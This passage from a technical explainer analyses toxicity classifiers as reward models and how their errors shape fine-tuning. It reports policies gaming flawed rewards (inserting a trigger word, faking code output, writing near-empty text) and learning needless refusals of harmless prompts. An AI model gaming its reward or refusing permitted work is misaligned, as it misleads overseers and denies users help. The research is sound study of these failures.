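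Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss. If 500 of 10,000 texts are toxic, the developer can balance the classes by dropping 9,000 harmless texts or by showing the model each toxic text 19 times. Dropping texts discards most of the examples of harmless language, and repetition makes it easier for the model to memorise the toxic texts.

Logit adjustment needs no retraining. If z is the logit for "toxic" and π the toxic share of the training data, the corrected logit is

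z′ = z + ln((1 − π) / π)

When 5% of the data is toxic, this adds 2.94 to every logit. The text with a 10% chance of being toxic goes from −2.20 to 0.75, which again gives a probability of 68%. Developers who plan to retrain anyway can instead add ln(π / (1 − π)) to the logit inside the training loss and leave it out when they use the model, so the model learns corrected logits directly.

For an ideal classifier, weighting toxic texts by w in training and flagging at 0.5 gives the same labels as training without weights and flagging at 1/(1 + w). The weight is therefore also how many times worse a miss is treated than a false alarm. Fully correcting for a 5% toxic share requires w = 19, which treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

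Giving toxic texts more weight can add many false alarms. Suppose harmless and toxic scores are normally distributed, with means two standard deviations apart, and 5% of 10,000 texts are toxic. Without weights, the most accurate classifier has a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 99.3%. A weight of 5 raises sensitivity to 63% and lowers specificity to 95.2%, and a weight of 19 brings both to 84%. Going from no weight to 19 catches 262 more toxic texts and adds 1,443 false alarms. A weight based on the stated harm of each kind of error is usually easier to defend than one that simply balances the classes.

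Training with weights can do more than lowering the threshold if the model is too small to learn everything, because the weights make it prioritize features that identify toxic text. A large model that already fits its training texts almost perfectly has little loss left to reweight, so the weights may have little effect. Developers should avoid combining a full weight with a lowered threshold, because this applies the same correction twice.

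These corrections don't help a reward model trained on pairs, because a pairwise loss ignores how rare toxic texts are.

### Using labels to fix the zero point

A reward model trained on pairs needs some information about single texts before its zero means anything. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added that information to the pairwise loss. Their "cost model" gives harmful answers high scores, the reverse of the reward models discussed so far. For each pair, the loss is

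loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁ · C₁) − log σ(s₂ · C₂)

Here C₁ is the score of the more harmful answer and C₂ is the score of the less harmful one. Each s is +1 if people labelled that answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The term comparing C₁ and C₂ is the ordinary pairwise loss. The label terms compare each answer with an imaginary one that scores zero and lies on the border between safe and harmful. Harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below.

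If a harmful answer scores 1 and a harmless one scores −2, the pairwise term is 0.05, and the label terms are 0.31 for the harmful answer and 0.13 for the harmless one. Subtracting 400 from both scores leaves the pairwise term at 0.05, because it depends only on the difference between them, but raises the harmful answer's label term to 399, which is nearly the whole loss.

When every score is off by the same amount, changing the threshold is enough to fix the problem. Labels are worth collecting when the offset varies between prompts, because a toxic answer to one prompt can then get a more harmless score than a polite answer to another. The label terms push the toxic answer's score to the harmful side of zero, which raises sensitivity without necessarily lowering specificity.

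Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and separately ranked the answers to each prompt. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model in each of three rounds. The models put 74% to 76% of test pairs in the right order and classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of answers correctly in rounds one, two and three. The fall after round one may reflect harder test data, because researchers wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful answers from round two on. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish harmful answers the model missed from safe answers it flagged. If half the answers in a test set are harmful and accuracy is 85.9%, sensitivity could be anywhere from 72% to 100%.

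Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the ranking term can cause harmless answers to be scored as harmful. They argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels, because k answers produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. They say five answers are enough to cause this.

The objection holds for a loss that uses each label once. Suppose all five answers are harmless and all scores start at zero. Four comparisons each push the least safe answer's score up with a strength of 0.5, while its label pushes the score down only once, also with a strength of 0.5, so the score moves to the harmful side. But the loss that Dai and colleagues printed includes both answers' labels with every pair, so the least safe answer's label counts four times and cancels the four comparisons. Ranking the answers is also compatible in principle with classifying them all as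 harmless, since scores of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 do both. A developer who copies the idea but counts each answer's label only once could still lose specificity.

Pandit and colleagues also report that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to keywords. For example, it marked as unsafe a reply that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith. They prefer a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on labels alone, which they report agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues had instead found their combined model much more effective at making answers harmless than using a plain safety classifier's logits as the cost. Each team found its own method better, but they used different data, so neither result settles whether comparisons should stay in the loss.

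*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also process images, makes the balance adjustable by multiplying the label terms by a factor k. A developer can train with a few values of k and compare sensitivity and specificity on labelled answers from the policy.

### Adding examples with more contrast

Neither labels nor weights help much if the training texts contain little evidence about toxicity. In their experiment with single adjectives, Joselowitz and colleagues kept the non-toxic examples fixed and gradually added toxic ones. Precision rose from 64% with no toxic examples to a peak of 74%, and recall stayed high throughout. When they fixed the toxic examples instead and added non-toxic ones, precision fell, as did the agreement between the recovered ranking and the true one.

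It's unclear which error the extra toxic examples reduced, because the paper doesn't say which class counts as positive and its comments support both readings. With the full dataset, precision was 0.745033, which equals 225/302, and recall was about 0.90, or 225 of 250. If toxic is the positive class, the reward model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 69%. If non-toxic is positive, the two figures swap. On either reading, I calculate that raising precision from 0.64 to 0.74 at that recall means the lower of the two rates rose from about 49% to 68%. Changing the threshold alone could not have achieved this while leaving the other rate almost unchanged, as it was here.

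Patel and colleagues got a similar result with ordinary text. They kept the number of pairs constant and varied the share in which the original model's answer was toxic and the fine-tuned model's was not. As this share increased, the recovered rewards came closer to the original classifier with every method they tried. They measured this with STARC, which calculates the distance between two sets of reward scores after removing differences in level and scale.

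Developers can raise this share by choosing prompts that often lead to toxic answers and discarding pairs in which both answers are harmless. To protect specificity, they should also include harmless texts that resemble the toxic ones, such as a user's report of an insult. If every added toxic example contains a slur and no harmless one does, the classifier can score well in training by detecting slurs.

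### A second scoring path for failures

Patel and colleagues' failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning gives extra attention to pairs that the reward model orders wrongly or scores almost equally. They call these pairs failures. The reward is the sum of two scores:

R(o) = R_base(o) + R_fail(o)

All pairs train the base path, but only the failures train the failure path. The method penalises large weights in the failure path to keep its correction modest. It also applies a stricter loss there, which may, for example, require the preferred text to outscore the other text by a wider margin. The failure loss starts with a weight of 10, which shrinks during training so that the model doesn't fit noise.

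The method can choose failures without any labels by taking the pairs in which the preferred text's score exceeds the rejected text's by the least, or falls furthest below it. In the experiments, this group started at 20% of the pairs and shrank to nothing over 100 rounds. If labels are available, the method can also select texts that score on the wrong side of zero, which also addresses a misplaced zero point. The printed pseudocode reverses this test for rejected texts, so the definition in the main text is the one to implement.

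The ordinary pairwise loss already gives difficult pairs more weight. In a batch with eight pairs that lead by 3 points, one that leads by 0.1 and one in the wrong order by 1 point, the last two supply about three quarters of the total gradient on the scores (calculated from the loss). The new method makes this emphasis much stronger. The second path may matter less than the name suggests, because in the paper's equations both paths are weighted sums of the same features, and adding them gives another weighted sum. However, the experiments used small two-layer networks, so an extra path could have added some capacity.

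The results below are for pairs generated with Pythia-410M. "Maximum entropy" is the ordinary pairwise loss, and "maximum margin" is a loss that stops penalising a pair once the preferred text scores higher than the other by a set amount.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin, standard | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy, standard | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
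| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures from small leads | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from small leads | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier in the table raised F1 from 0.760 to 0.802 and AUC from 0.885 to 0.922. If scores for toxic and non-toxic text are normally distributed with equal spreads, that AUC gain would raise sensitivity from about 52% to 64% at 95% specificity (our calculation).

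The new method was correct on 82.5% of 10,000 Jigsaw comments, compared with 77.0% for the standard method. Most of the gain seems to come from catching more toxic text. Among comments that Detoxify classed as obscene, there were 496 that only the new method got right and 89 that only the standard method got right. For threats, the counts were 31 and 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

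Patel and colleagues then fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters, on the recovered rewards. About 6% of its outputs were toxic after training with the failure-aware reward, against roughly 9% with the standard one and 4% with the original classifier. This is encouraging evidence that the failure-aware reward's better ranking also makes the fine-tuned model less toxic. However, the experiment tested only one small model, and someone who has the original classifier would do better to use it.

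The most accurate variants were also the furthest from the original classifier's scores. Choosing failures by small leads increased the STARC distance from 0.709 to 0.822 with maximum entropy, and from 0.686 to 0.850 with maximum margin. According to the paper's text, this kind of variant has the lowest distance, but the paper's table shows the reverse. The distance doesn't matter to someone who only wants a toxicity detector, but the variants that choose failures from labels are better for an auditor who wants to know what the original reward was.

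The paper includes a theorem that failures shrink the set of rewards compatible with the data, and the team concludes that distance from the true reward can't increase. This doesn't follow, because a smaller set can leave out the rewards closest to the true one. The shrinkage is also less useful than it sounds, because if a reward satisfies the original margins, multiplying all its scores by a large enough number satisfies the stricter ones too, without changing how it ranks any text. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

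The method also has a weakness when the labels or pairs are noisy. It can't distinguish a pair in which fine-tuning made the answer worse from a failure, so it will focus most on that pair. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it may mistake ambiguity for error. When they tested different mixes of pairs, it was no better than the standard methods, and sometimes slightly worse, if few pairs went from toxic to non-toxic. It makes sense to improve the pairs before using the method.

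### Estimating a distribution over rewards

Bou and colleagues' *The Alignment Auditor* addresses thin evidence by estimating how uncertain each weight is. It starts from a normal distribution centred on zero for every weight, before seeing any data. Each pair then makes some weights more plausible and others less, according to

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = σ(α · θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))

where θ is the list of weights, φ(o) the features of a text and α a fixed scale. The result is a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. If the pairs say nothing about a feature, its weight keeps a wide distribution.

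The team split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. The distributions narrowed with every round. The team describes this as systematically reducing ambiguity, which is true but makes the rounds sound more important than they are. In an exact calculation, five rounds give the same final distribution as processing all the pairs at once. Any benefit from using rounds must come from the method's approximation, which is optimised for 3,000 steps per round, or 15,000 in total.

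The distribution also narrowed only modestly for each weight. The logarithm of its overall volume, which the paper uses to measure narrowing, fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. If the method uses all 2,048 of Llama-3.2-1B's features, that works out to a drop of about 16% in the typical standard deviation.

Model size had a larger effect on detection. At a specificity of 95%, the sensitivity calculated from the gap between toxic and harmless scores is about 37% for Llama-3.2-1B and 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on pairs rose only from 75.2% to 77.3%, so the larger model improved mainly at scoring single texts on a common scale, which a threshold depends on.

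Bou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the average reward from each round, and the results showed why the amount of evidence matters. With the first-round reward, the policy learned to avoid toxic words by hardly writing anything. It continued one angry prompt with "Edit. And" and another with "Mcument?)". Training was unstable, and the policy ended up more toxic than those trained on later rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier, and the text was fluent again. But the fluent text wasn't always relevant. A policy trained on the second-round reward continued a sentence about women getting back at men with praise for a charity that helps girls in India.

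The first-round reward was learned from only a fifth of the pairs, so lack of data is enough to explain its failure. Fine-tuning also used only the average reward and ignored the uncertainty around it. The plausible rewards should give different scores to strange fragments, and training that accounted for those differences might have avoided producing such text.

### When several rewards fit equally well

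Researchers disagree about what to do when the data leave several rewards equally plausible. Joselowitz et al. call this a strength. They suggest that their eight similarly accurate rewards for the 70M model, which all had an F1 above 0.80 but differed in strictness, reflect the variety of human preferences. A developer could pick the one that suits the task or combine several. Patel et al. and Bou et al., whose teams overlap with that of Joselowitz et al., treat this ambiguity as a defect to reduce.

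The link to human preferences is weak. The eight rewards are snapshots from different passes through one training run, not estimates from eight groups of people. The underlying texts came from a policy trained on one classifier, so nothing in the data ties a stricter reward to people who want stricter moderation. Rewards can also score similarly on a test without being good. In the failed fine-tuning case, seven rewards had an F1 of 0.69, barely above the 0.67 that a constant label can reach on a balanced set.

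The ambiguity is a defect for an auditor. If one plausible reward penalises threats heavily and another hardly penalises them at all, the auditor can't tell whether the original training discouraged threats. If the auditor chose the more sensible reward, it would reflect the auditor's preferences instead of the model's.

A developer looking for a usable classifier can train several rewards and keep the one with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, as long as the developer chooses on one set of labelled answers and reports results on another. Otherwise the chosen reward will look better than it is. Averaging the rewards can also reduce random errors, but only after the developer has put their scores on a common scale, since a reward with scores near 400 would otherwise determine every label.

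## Turning the score into a reward

Before fine-tuning, the developer chooses which of the classifier's outputs to use as the reward. It can be the logit, the probability computed from it, a yes/no label, or a series of scores, one per sentence. The choice matters most for a classifier that flags too little toxic text, because some of these rewards discard what it has learned about toxicity.

Suppose a classifier gives a toxic answer a logit of 2 and a harmless answer a logit of 5, where higher means less toxic. With a threshold of 0, it flags neither. Lowering both logits by 3.5 would put the threshold halfway between them. The last column shows the calculated difference in reward after that change.

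| Reward | Toxic answer | Harmless answer | Difference | Difference with logits 3.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of "non-toxic" | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Label (1 if unflagged) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training depends on differences in reward between answers. A logit reward keeps these differences in full despite the misplaced threshold, while a probability reward loses most of them and a label reward loses them all.

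### Why an offset cancels

Fine-tuning usually maximises the classifier's reward minus a penalty for drift, R(x, y) − β · log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]. The policy that achieves the highest average has a known form:

P\*(y | x) = P₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers to the prompt, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the formula by solving it for R, which gives R = β log(P\*/P₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the total reward leaves β log Z − β log(P/P\*). The average of the second term over the policy's answers is β times the KL divergence between P and P\*. A KL divergence is never negative, so the total is highest when P equals P\*.

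Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so P\* stays the same. Because each prompt has its own Z(x), this holds even if the constant differs between prompts, although such an offset makes a single threshold useless. The same cancellation happens within a single training step, for which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of training on unreliable rewards, derives the same formula with the step size in place of 1/β.

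For two answers to the same prompt, the formula gives

P\*(toxic) / P\*(harmless) = P₀(toxic) / P₀(harmless) · exp((R_toxic − R_harmless) / β)

With the logits in the table and β = 1, the toxic answer becomes about 20 times rarer relative to the harmless one, even though the classifier labels both "non-toxic".

A reward model with a sensitivity of 0% at its threshold can therefore still change the policy, in either direction. For the poor 70M reward in the study by Joselowitz and colleagues, the average scores for toxic and harmless comments were both above 400 and 1.19 points apart. With that policy's drift penalty of 0.035, the formula would change the odds by a factor of e³⁴ (1.19 / 0.035 = 34), in favour of whichever kind of comment had the higher average. The penalty was far too weak to prevent such a shift, and only the short training run limited the damage. Yes/no labels from the same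 model would have left the policy unchanged.

The offset doesn't always cancel. If the algorithm discounts later rewards, a positive offset favours short answers, because the reward comes sooner. If the developer scores each sentence separately and sums the scores, an offset of 5 adds 5 points per sentence and favours long answers. PPO's second network also has to learn to predict a reward near 400 before its estimates are useful, which can make early training unstable. Subtracting the average score on the starting policy's answers removes all three problems or makes them small, and takes one line of code.

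### Logit or probability

The logistic function is steep near zero and flat at both ends, so an offset in the logits changes the difference between two answers' probability rewards. Two answers with logits of −1 and 1 have probabilities that differ by 0.46. If an offset moves the logits to 5 and 7, the probabilities differ by less than 0.006, about 80 times less. With β at 0.1, training would make the toxic answer about 100 times rarer in the first case and 6% rarer in the second.

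A raw logit avoids this but has no upper limit, so the policy can keep increasing its reward by making harmless text sound even more harmless, and may end up writing gushing replies. Raising the logit of a polite refusal from 9.6 to 12 adds 2.4 to a logit reward but less than 0.0001 to a probability reward. Logits also need a much larger β than probabilities do. Logits commonly differ by 3 points, and with β at 0.1 that difference multiplies the odds by e³⁰, so the penalty for drift barely restrains the policy.

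A sensible compromise is to subtract a well-chosen threshold from the logit and cap the result on the harmless side, at the point where human raters stop seeing any difference in toxicity. This keeps the ranking among toxic and borderline answers, which an under-flagging classifier often gets right, and gives no extra reward for making a harmless answer sound nicer.

GRPO changes the comparison because it normalises rewards within each group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive factor, then leaves the normalised rewards unchanged. In a group of two, a difference of 0.006 therefore counts as much as a difference of 0.46, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing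 by zero.

This rescaling makes a probability reward usable when its values fall in a narrow range, but it also magnifies noise. If 2% of a policy's answers are toxic, about 85% of groups of eight contain no toxic answer (0.98^8 ≈ 0.85). Their scores still differ slightly, and GRPO scales those differences up to the same spread as in any other group. Most of the training signal then rewards the blandest wording among eight harmless answers. A label reward with few false alarms gives most of these groups no signal, which is appropriate because none of their answers is toxic.

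### A score for each sentence

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which part was toxic. To show this, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave each sentence a reward equal to the running toxicity score before it minus the score after it. If the running score of a three-sentence answer goes from 0 to 0.05, then 0.60, then 0.55, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05, so the second sentence receives nearly all of the penalty.

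These rewards add up to −0.55, while the reward for the whole text is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The two totals always differ by the same constant, so without discounting both rewards favour the same policy. The improvement Wu and colleagues found must have come from faster learning, and their curves show toxicity falling sooner, though their method needed more queries per answer.

Scoring by sentence doesn't fix under-flagging. If a sentence of veiled contempt raises the running score from 0.05 to 0.07, the penalty is only 0.02. The method can also reward a sentence for diluting an earlier insult, which is why the third sentence in the example earned a small bonus. With yes/no labels, a polite closing sentence that brought the running score back under the threshold would earn a full point, although the insult is still in the text. And because Perspective API ignores everything after the first 501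 characters, every later sentence would get a reward of zero. That didn't affect Wu and colleagues, who stopped at 48 tokens.

### Labels and Youden's J

A label reward pays 1 for an unflagged answer and 0 for a flagged one. If a share p of the policy's answers is toxic, the mean reward is

(1 − p) · specificity + p · (1 − sensitivity) = specificity − J · p

where J is Youden's J. A harmless answer earns J more than a toxic one on average. If J is 0.5, cutting the toxic share by 10 percentage points raises the mean reward by only 0.05, half as much as with perfect labels. A classifier that gives every answer the same label has a J of 0, and the policy gains nothing by changing.

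Some algorithms subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. For these, J alone scales the signal, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, point out in their survey of 58 studies of unreliable rewards. For GRPO, Rad and colleagues derive the difference between the average normalised reward of good and bad answers as

gap = J / σ, with σ = √(q(1 − q))

where q is the mean reward. A larger gap means faster learning.

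These papers, which concern answers to maths and programming problems, call an answer "positive" if the checker accepts it. Their "false positive" is a bad answer that earns a reward, which corresponds to a missed toxic text here, and their "false negative" corresponds to a false alarm.

The table applies the formula to the error rates of the good 70M and 410M rewards. The 70M reward is cautious (50% sensitivity, 99.2% specificity, J = 0.49), while the 410M reward is sensitive (95.2% sensitivity, 74.0% specificity, J = 0.69). All gaps are calculated, and those for groups of 8 and 16 are averages over every possible number of flags in a group instead of using J/σ.

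| Toxic share and group size | Cautious classifier | Sensitive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, very large groups | 2.12 | 1.47 |
| 10%, groups of 16 | 1.57 | 1.42 |
| 10%, groups of 8 | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| 50%, very large groups | 1.13 | 1.42 |
| 50%, groups of 8 | 0.99 | 1.30 |

In large groups, the better classifier depends on how often the policy's answers are toxic. When only 10% are toxic, the cautious classifier is better. Most of the sensitive classifier's flags are then false alarms, which inflate the standard deviation σ. The cautious classifier rarely flags anything, so its σ is small and each flag has a large effect. When half the answers are toxic, the cautious classifier's misses do more harm, and the sensitive classifier is better.

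But J/σ assumes very large groups, and developers often use eight answers per prompt, as Rad and colleagues did. If one answer in a group of eight is flagged, its normalised reward is −√7, or about −2.65, however rare flags are overall. In a very large group, an answer flagged by the cautious classifier would get −4.06 when 10% of answers are toxic. Small groups therefore limit how much a rare flag can count, and the cautious classifier loses its advantage.

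The same pattern appears in the share of groups that update the policy. When 10% of answers are toxic, the cautious classifier flags 5.7% of all answers, and only about 38% of groups of eight contain a flagged answer. The other 62% have eight identical rewards and produce no update. With the sensitive classifier, 96% of groups contain both flagged and unflagged answers, but about 71% of its flags fall on harmless answers.

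Raw scores can produce a larger gap between harmless and toxic answers than labels from the same classifier. With scores, the gap in very large groups is the difference between the mean scores for harmless and toxic text, divided by the overall standard deviation. When 10% of answers are toxic, the published means and spreads give a gap of 2.09 for the good 410M reward, compared with 1.47 from its labels. For the good 70M reward, the gap is 1.55 with scores and 2.12 with labels, because its scores for harmless text vary widely and converting them to labels removes much of that variation. When half the answers are toxic, scores produce the larger gap for both models.

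### Testing the theory with random errors

According to Rad and colleagues, the sign of J decides whether training works. If J is positive, the share of bad answers falls towards zero, and errors only slow the fall. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, it gets worse. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the programs' test results. They ran each setting five times and used no drift penalty.

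The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. With clean rewards it reached 20.8%, and at J = 0.7 it reached 18.6%. At J = 0 it barely improved, to 13.4%, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. This ordering fits the theory well. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so we don't know whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

Rad and colleagues also compared two kinds of error at the same J of 0.3. Accuracy reached 14.6% when the reward accepted 70% of wrong answers and 16.0% when it rejected 70% of correct ones. They conclude that accepting bad answers is especially dangerous. This may not carry over to toxicity, where it would mean that misses are worse than false alarms. Their model started with 87% wrong answers, which gives a J/σ of 0.68 for the reward that accepts wrong answers and 1.56 for the one that rejects correct ones. For a policy with 10%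 toxic answers, the same formula gives 1.76 for a classifier that misses 70% of toxic text and 0.68 for one that flags 70% of harmless text. With groups of eight, the values are closer, at 0.76 and 0.60, but the classifier that misses toxic text still has the higher one (arithmetic).

The theory also predicts that late in training, the share of bad answers after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the reward never rejects a good answer, but only 1/t if it sometimes does. Rad and colleagues say their experiment supports this, but it seems to show the opposite, since the reward that never rejected a correct answer did worse. The most likely explanation is that a model with over 80% wrong answers was far from the late stage.

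Even random errors can do more damage than you would expect from J. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, which gives a J of 0.4, while a Qwen model of similar size tolerated 40%. With a drift penalty, J affects where training ends as well as how long it takes, because a model trained on a weaker reward settles closer to its starting point.

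### Reward variance

Training can also be slow when the reward model is accurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that policy-gradient training makes little progress if the reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, even when it ranks every answer correctly. A less accurate reward model whose scores are more spread out can then improve the true reward faster. The spread depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a classifier that works well for training one language model may barely improve another.

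An under-flagging classifier is prone to this because its labels are nearly all 1 and its probabilities cluster close to 1. For the cautious classifier, the calculated variance of the label reward is 0.19 when half the answers are toxic, 0.054 when 10% are and 0.013 when 1% are. The training signal therefore shrinks as training makes toxic answers rarer, which would also happen with a perfect classifier. Toxic prompts help because they keep the variance up.

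High variance doesn't make a reward good, though. At a toxic share of 10%, the sensitive classifier's label reward has a variance of 0.22, four times that of the cautious classifier. Only about 20% of that variance comes from the difference between toxic and harmless answers, compared with 40% for the cautious classifier. For both classifiers, the rest comes from giving different labels to answers that are equally toxic or equally harmless.

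### When the errors follow a pattern

A classifier with fixed weights gives the same text the same score every time, and it misses whole kinds of abuse. The theory of Rad and colleagues instead treats each error as random and independent, so the classifier might catch a toxic answer that it missed before. The formula for P\* shows how much this difference matters. If 10% of the starting policy's answers are toxic and β is 0.1, the toxic share after ideal training is as follows (arithmetic).

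| Type of error | Cautious classifier | Sensitive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fresh for each answer | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Fixed, same text always gets the same label | 5.3% | 0.7% |

If the classifier's errors stay fixed, training removes almost all flagged answers and leaves the unflagged ones in their original proportions. Before training, 5 of every 94.3 answers that the cautious classifier leaves unflagged are toxic, so more training can't lower the toxic share below 5 / 94.3, or 5.3%. The sensitive classifier allows a lower toxic share, but ideal training also eliminates the 26% of harmless answers that it flags. These figures assume that the policy reweights whole answers and learns nothing more general. A real policy might stop producing veiled insults along with open ones because they resemble each other, or it might shift towards veiled ones.

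Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested patterned errors directly by training two language models on arithmetic problems with a checker that was perfect except for one planted fault. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word, mostly kept reasoning correctly and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", they began to write imitation code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% in that case, against 85.6% with a checker without the fault.

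The error rate at the start didn't predict the outcome. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one on either side. Accepting them on only one side halved the range of errors it let through, yet training went worse, apparently because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Two better predictors were how often the starting model already produced the trigger and the trigger's "conditional advantage", the average normalised reward that a perfect checker would give to the answers containing it. Common triggers led to collapse when they went with bad answers and to a plateau when they went with good ones. Rare triggers that went with bad answers tended to die out.

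Developers can estimate both quantities for a toxicity classifier before training. They group the starting policy's labelled answers by style (sarcasm, rhetorical questions, insults in another language) and look for styles that are common, often toxic and rarely flagged.

Toxicity training probably rewards a policy less for finding such a blind spot than arithmetic training does. A policy that always wrote in a style the classifier never flags would raise its mean reward from q to 1. In the arithmetic experiments, the models started with a reward of about 0.2, so a trigger could raise it by 0.8. With 10% toxic answers, the gain works out to 0.06 for the cautious classifier and 0.33 for the sensitive one. Harmless answers are easy to write and already earn the full reward from the cautious classifier, so switching to veiled abuse would add little. This changes if a second reward, such as one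 for helpfulness, favors some toxic answers. It also changes with continuous scores, because text in a blind spot can then score higher than ordinary polite text.

Systematic false alarms did less harm in the arithmetic experiments. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other padded its answers with repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, though with a delay. In toxicity training, avoiding false alarms may itself cause harm, for example if the policy stops mentioning gay people.

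Gupta and Joshi reach the same general conclusion in their survey, that whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. But 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey also excludes reward models trained on human preferences unless they bear on checker errors. It is plausible that the conclusion applies to toxicity classifiers, but this is largely untested.

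### Corrections for noisy labels

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to undo the effect of known error rates. In the terms used here, the backward correction replaces the label reward r with

corrected reward = (r − miss rate) / J

where the miss rate is 1 minus sensitivity. For the cautious classifier, an unflagged answer now earns 1.02 and a flagged one −1.02. For the sensitive classifier the values are 1.38 and −0.07. In both cases, toxic answers average 0 and harmless ones average 1, as they would with perfect labels. The weakness is the division by J, which magnifies noise when J is small. Someone also has to know both error rates.

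The forward correction needs only the specificity. It multiplies the update by a weight of −specificity for a flagged answer and 1 − specificity for an unflagged one. For the cautious classifier, these weights are −0.992 and 0.008. Harmless answers then have an average weight of 0 and toxic ones an average weight of −J, so training moves in the right direction at J times the normal speed. This suits toxicity classifiers because their specificity is usually easier to measure than their sensitivity.

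Either correction has to come after group normalisation or replace it. Both only shift and rescale the label, so normalising afterwards would undo them.

In tests on maths problems with a real rule-based checker, the forward correction, combined with a small model that rechecked some rejected answers, raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points across four models. Cai and colleagues also tried artificial errors that depended on an answer's format. Training on the faulty rewards lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. The corrected runs also dropped the usual group normalisation, so the gain may not come from the correction alone. The checker's rate of rejecting correct answers depended on format, but it accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, so the test provides little evidence about blind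 spots.

Neither correction can recover abuse that the classifier misses. The corrected reward still has only two values, and a veiled insult earns the same 1.02 as a polite reply. Egashira and colleagues say the correction effectively changes the learning rate. With a drift penalty, the backward correction for a J of 0.49 has about the same effect as halving β, which is simpler. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed in another study where the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied. They also report that nobody has tried either correction on errors that a policy can exploit.

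Replacing the reward on some training steps looks more promising. Egashira and colleagues switched to the perfect checker on every tenth step, and the runs that had stalled mostly recovered. The runs that had collapsed needed it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct answers, because the steps with the perfect checker now determined what else they learned. For toxicity, human ratings or a much larger guard model would have to stand in for the perfect checker. Either would help only with abuse that it catches and the small classifier misses.

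## Balancing missed toxicity against needless refusals during fine-tuning

The policy receives full reward for any kind of toxicity the classifier misses, so training does not discourage it. If the classifier flags harmless text, the policy learns to avoid that text, and refusing is often the easiest way to do so, because classifiers rarely flag refusals such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

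### What each error teaches the policy

Suppose an unflagged answer gets a reward of 1 and a flagged one gets 0, with the drift penalty β set to 0.1. On a harmless prompt, a refusal gets 1, while a real answer's average reward equals the classifier's specificity. This average is 0.992 for the cautious classifier (50% sensitivity, 99.2% specificity) and 0.74 for the sensitive one (95.2% and 74.0%). If the starting policy refuses 3% of harmless prompts and the classifier's errors are random, ideal training raises the refusal rate to a calculated 3.2% with the cautious classifier and 29% with the sensitive one.

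False alarms usually follow a pattern, though, so the policy can keep answering while avoiding whatever triggers them. With the same reward and β, a kind of harmless answer that the classifier always flags becomes about 22,000 times rarer relative to other harmless answers. If the classifier reacts to the word "gay" or to a dialect, the policy mostly stops using it. A policy can also become bland or, worse, write almost nothing, as one did after Bou and colleagues trained it on an early reward estimate.

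Misses are harder to notice because fine-tuning leaves the missed toxicity in place. That toxicity can even become more common if the reward scores toxic text higher than harmless text, as may have happened with the poor 70M reward.

Needless refusals can appear even when the classifier raises no false alarms, because refusing a harmless question isn't toxic and so gets the highest score even from a perfect classifier. An experiment by the Qwen Team shows how severe this problem can become.

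### The Qwen3Guard experiment

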